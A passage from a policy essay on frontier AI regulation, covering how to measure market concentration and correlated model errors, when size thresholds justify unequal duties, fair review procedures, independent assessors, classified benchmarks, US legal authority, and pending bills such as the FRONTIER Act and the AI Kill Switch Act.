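**Market share.** A standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds the squares of the companies' shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of users, the result is:

**0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38**

Squaring each developer's share of users and adding the results gives the chance that two users picked at random depend on the same developer. With ten developers of equal size, that chance is 0.10. The regulator has to count users by the developer of the underlying model, not by product name, because a hundred applications may all run on one company's model.

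To measure how much critical services depend on an AI model, a regulator could adapt a method that European financial supervisors use for technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms submit registers of their contracts with these suppliers. The supervisors use the registers to judge how many important functions rely on each supplier and how hard that supplier would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and placed all 19 under direct oversight. An AI regulator could collect similar registers from hospitals, power companies and public agencies. The registers would have to name the model as well as the supplier, since one cloud company may offer models from several developers.

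Using models from several developers reduces risk less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. Exam questions are very different from a hospital's daily work, but a regulator could use the same method with realistic tasks.

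SB 27 would require very large developers to report on their models' abilities, how they divide their computing among different uses, and the results of employee surveys, including how much employees say AI speeds up their work. These reports could show whether safety work shrinks as competition grows. A regulator could also look for pressure to release early by comparing how long a company tests models released soon after a rival's launch with how long it tests its other models. If the averages were 25 days and 40 days, the company would need to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, since a small update needs less testing than a new model.

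These methods can show where a problem is building up, but they are not yet good enough to set an exact threshold. Nobody has shown, for example, that a market becomes unsafe when one developer supplies 40% of hospitals. The European method avoids this difficulty because it leads only to closer supervision, which supervisors can justify on rougher evidence than a ban would need.

### When unequal reach justifies unequal duties

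Whether a developer's size or number of users should matter depends on how the harm happens. Suppose two equally capable models each give dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in 100,000. The one with 200 million users harms 2,000 people, and the one with 2 million users harms 20. This difference justifies monitoring the first model more strictly, even though both would do equally well in a test. The EU lets its officials consider the number of users when they decide whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

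If the danger is that one person will use a model to build a weapon, the number of other users makes little difference. Exempting a model because it has few users would save its developer some money, but it would also show an attacker which model to use.

| Duty | Should size or reach matter? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, once a model passes the first filter | No | One copy in the wrong hands may be enough |
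| Protection of the model against theft | No | A thief gains the same ability from either company |
| Monitoring for widespread errors | Yes, by number of users | The same error rate harms more people |
| Plans for outages, and notice before major changes | Yes, by dependence of critical services | More services stop at once |
| Limits on automated AI research | Yes, by research computing | More computing can mean faster progress |
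| Regular public reports and fees | Yes, by revenue | Fixed costs weigh more on small companies |

Regulators can check a size rule by listing the pairs of comparable models it treats differently and naming, for each pair, a harm that would be greater from the larger developer's model. If they can't name one, and the cost of complying doesn't explain the difference either, the rule favours one company over another. The $500 million threshold passes this check for regular reports, because the cost of complying is a fair reason for the difference. It would fail if a state used it to decide which models to test for help with biological weapons.

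Mowshowitz argues that the two new California bills put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. He therefore rejects the charge, which some critics make against frontier laws, that the bills help the largest companies keep out competitors. He is right about the direct effect, since duties that begin above a size threshold mostly burden the leaders. A small rival would have more reason to object if the same duties applied to everyone. The leaders could still benefit if hospitals and banks came to regard regulated developers as the only safe suppliers.

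The cost of testing does not justify exempting small developers with dangerous models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the UK's Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 in total, estimated from the median cost per run. A public institute has already built the range and can test small companies' models on it too.

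## Who applies the threshold, and how it is reviewed

Officials can apply even a well-designed threshold unevenly. They might test one company's model but not its rival's, give one developer a month to reply and another an afternoon, or forget how they decided a similar case a year earlier. De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. Her concern is whether officials follow a set process or use their discretion.

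### From notice to appeal

De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. When a review begins, the regulator should tell the developer which ability it is worried about, which test it will use and what the consequences could be. It should send the same notice to the developers of all comparable models. In June 2026, Amazon's report led to action against Anthropic alone, although other models could do at least some of the same work.

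The regulator should test rival models in the same period, with the same tasks and tools. If it tests one in March and the other in September, the later model may score higher only because the testers' harness has improved. To check a particular bypass, testers should try the same requests on every comparable model before anyone restricts one. Anthropic's own comparison in June took less than three weeks.

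The regulator should put its finding in writing, giving the model's score, the margin of error, the cut-off, and the comparable models it considered. It should also keep a record of its decisions and either follow them in later cases or explain why it didn't. For example, if it gives one developer 14 days to repair a serious bypass, a rival whose model has similar abilities and an equally serious bypass should also get 14 days, unless the regulator can point to a relevant difference, such as attackers already using the bypass. If the regulator later decides that 14 days was a mistake, it should change the period for everyone and reopen any cases still affected.

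The developer needs to see the regulator's evidence so that it can dispute the test conditions, propose a fix or name a comparable model that the regulator left alone. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions for national security. In an emergency, the regulator may have to act first and hear the developer within days. The regulator should define an emergency in advance, because otherwise it could deny a hearing to whichever company it trusts least.

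Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of government access, but De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 review left unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. She wants developers to be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She would also limit reviews to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. A fixed list would make decisions easier to compare.

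Automatic release protects developers from endless delay, but it can let untested models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this problem in a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could test only two models a month and five arrived on the same day, the other three could miss the deadline and be released untested, even if all five were equally capable. The regulator therefore needs enough staff for busy months and a quick test to decide which models to examine first.

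Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear appeals. If only restricted developers can appeal, the process will correct only decisions that were too strict. Rivals and members of the public should therefore be able to ask why the regulator left a comparable model unrestricted.

### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

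The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

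This would protect assessors from pressure by developers better than from pressure by the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was in a legal fight with Anthropic. A centre that depends on the department for its work may hesitate to say that the NSA misjudged a model. The arrangement would be safer if the assessor also sent its findings to Congress or an inspector general.

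Private assessors can have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top ratings. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

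Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Even honest, independent assessors can treat comparable models differently if they use different methods. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private assessors. The assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but each would propose its own tests. If the threshold were 70% and two assessors would score the same model at 66% and 74%, the developer could stay below the threshold by choosing the first assessor. The regulator could detect such gaps by having every assessor test the same few models each year.

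### Public and classified thresholds

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps test answers out of training data, so developers can't raise or lower a model's score by preparing it for particular tasks.

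The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Hickok notes that even a model's developers may not know its score if they lack security clearance. The order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

Secrecy can also favour the large companies that saw the framework in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. A company that knows what reviewers will ask for can build the right safeguards early and plan its release date around the review. A rival with an equally capable model may learn this only during the review and lose weeks as a result.

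By mid-October the White House had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could not independently check the American results before release.

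De Mooy suggests publishing the first filter and keeping the detailed tests secret. American export rules have worked this way for decades, with published limits on things like encryption key length and computer hardware performance but classified methods of assessment. She also wants the government to state publicly which kinds of ability it reviews, what evidence it needs and how the NSA's director decides.

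The regulator should also publish the cut-off, the margin for comparable models, the number of attempts and the rule for doubtful cases. The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for these general rules than for the test items and the weaknesses they could reveal. A developer that knew the cut-off might try to stay just below it, but that would be hard without seeing the tasks, and a retest would catch many such attempts. The regulator could release old tasks once they were no longer useful or dangerous.

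Outsiders would still need a way to know that the regulator gave rival models the same secret test. Before each round, the regulator could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks, a short code that reveals nothing about them but changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with clearance could later confirm that every model got the same version, then compare the scores of models that the regulator treated differently.

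De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She wants it to announce any restriction promptly and give the reason. Yearly totals alone would not reveal unequal treatment, because they would combine very different models.

### What US law allows without a new statute

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't give them new powers over companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that a compulsory licensing system would need a basis in an existing or new statute, and that Executive Order 14409 cites none. The government can still make voluntary agreements with developers. De Mooy mentions that it might also try to compel access to models under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial supply.

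It can also use export controls, as it did in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence for certain exports, often of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June directive was also a letter to one company, but it was far broader.

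A private letter suits a case where one exporter has one suspicious customer. It is a poor way to treat comparable models alike, because it binds only the company that receives it, and that company's rivals may not know why the department sent it. Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance on the danger, how to fix it and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness.

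The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), a federal appeals court held that an agency must treat like cases alike or identify a relevant difference. A developer in Anthropic's position would want a very similar rule.

The export-control law of 2018 largely exempts the Commerce Department from this kind of review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't rely on the ordinary rule that agencies must treat like cases alike. Officials can therefore use export controls to restrict one model quickly, with unusually little legal pressure to explain why they left a comparable one alone.

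American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could review films in advance, but only if the censor acted quickly and had to justify any ban in court, and the court ruled promptly. A model review with strict deadlines would be easier to defend under this standard than an open-ended one.

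It is unclear how far these protections cover AI models. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that export licensing of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. Published model weights resemble published code, so open-weight developers may have a stronger free-speech claim than companies that only sell access to a model, which is less clearly a form of publishing. The government could reply that people run weights to perform tasks and seldom read them to learn what the developer thinks.

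### The lawsuits

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the June order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its authority under the export-control law and other laws. The company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

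The government lifted the controls about a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The court does not appear to have ruled on the main legal question, whether the department can use export controls this way, so officials could try it again.

Anthropic has had more success in its separate case against the Pentagon. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had no credible threat to justify calling the company a supply chain risk, and had done so in retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). The ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect that the Commerce Department was also retaliating in June, though it doesn't prove it. It also shows that a court may look closely at a national-security explanation when one company gets unusually harsh treatment.

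### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that would give the government clearer powers, some about testing and others mainly about emergencies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the earliest, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* covers a less strict draft that relies on transparency and private verification. That draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

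In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill includes a revenue threshold and a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The entries for the three latest bills come from Hashim and colleagues.

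| Bill | What it covers | Who tests or checks | Power to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above a compute threshold | Energy Department | Developers must submit models for testing before sale |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Models above 10^26 operations | Licensed private verifiers | No government approval needed before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for big spenders | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary can issue temporary emergency orders |
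| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a compute threshold | Mainly concerns shutdown, not testing | Homeland Security Secretary can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval before release |
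| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to hold comparable models to one standard, because the government would set the safety requirements and run the tests. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so its assessors would have more room to disagree.

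The Kill Switch Act would exempt a dangerous model that earns $400 million a year but cover a comparable one that earns $600 million.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out an emergency procedure in detail. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined by much the same levels of death, injury and damage as in the state laws. The procedure would work as follows:

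1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It lasts for up to 45 days, and Congress gets a copy within 3 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. It can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
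4. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary.

Anthropic would have had much stronger rights under this procedure than it had in June. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, so the dispute could have ended before Anthropic could ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

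The emergency section also doesn't require the Secretary to consider comparable models. It does require a technical assessment for a final order, which would encourage consistency, but only if the department has published relevant methods. A Secretary could avoid this duty by never publishing any. Congress could fix both problems by requiring the department to publish methods, and by requiring the Secretary to list the comparable models each order leaves out and explain why.

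Another clause would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the June directive, because officials could have relied on a different reason, such as foreign military use. The Center for American Progress's proposal would handle such cases better, because it calls for disclosure and court review of any restriction, "regardless of the authority used". It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction.

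It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and limits on state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A coalition of advocacy groups had meanwhile urged senators to require independent audits and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards (ARI 2026). None of the three latest bills would override stronger state laws, so developers could still face different rules in different states.

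### Ways to update a threshold

If Congress writes the threshold into law, every developer can see it and officials can't quietly move it for one company. But the stalled Senate talks show that changing it could take a long time, so the threshold may be out of date for years.

An agency can usually change a threshold by rule faster than Congress can by law. It also normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments, so small developers can object as well as large ones. The July FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold this way but not lower it, even though the official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill relies heavily on this official but creates the post in a single line of definitions.

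The FRONTIER Act would require a review of the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule. That is too slow to keep up with improvements in algorithms. A yearly review, with extra ones after major technical advances, would be more useful. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for officials to move the threshold just because a favoured company's model is about to cross it.

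Emergency orders should expire automatically, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, because officials then have to look at the evidence again. By then a comparable model may be on sale, or the developer may have repaired the fault. Expiry is riskier for the threshold itself, because every model, however dangerous, would be exempt if Congress failed to renew the threshold in time. De Mooy suggests a milder form of expiry, which would send the review system back to Congress if officials repeatedly failed to report on it.

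These methods work best together. Congress could define the harm, the developers' rights and the limits on emergency powers in a statute, and leave the tests and cut-offs to an agency that reviews them every year. The existing threshold would stay in force until the agency replaced it.

Every update also creates a risk of unequal treatment. Suppose the agency raises a cut-off from 70% to 75% in January, but only for models tested from then on. A model that scored 72% in December would still be restricted, while one that scored 72% in February would not. The agency should therefore apply the new cut-off to existing and new models on the same day. If it lowers the cut-off, developers of existing models may need time to comply, but a comparable new model should get the same deadline.
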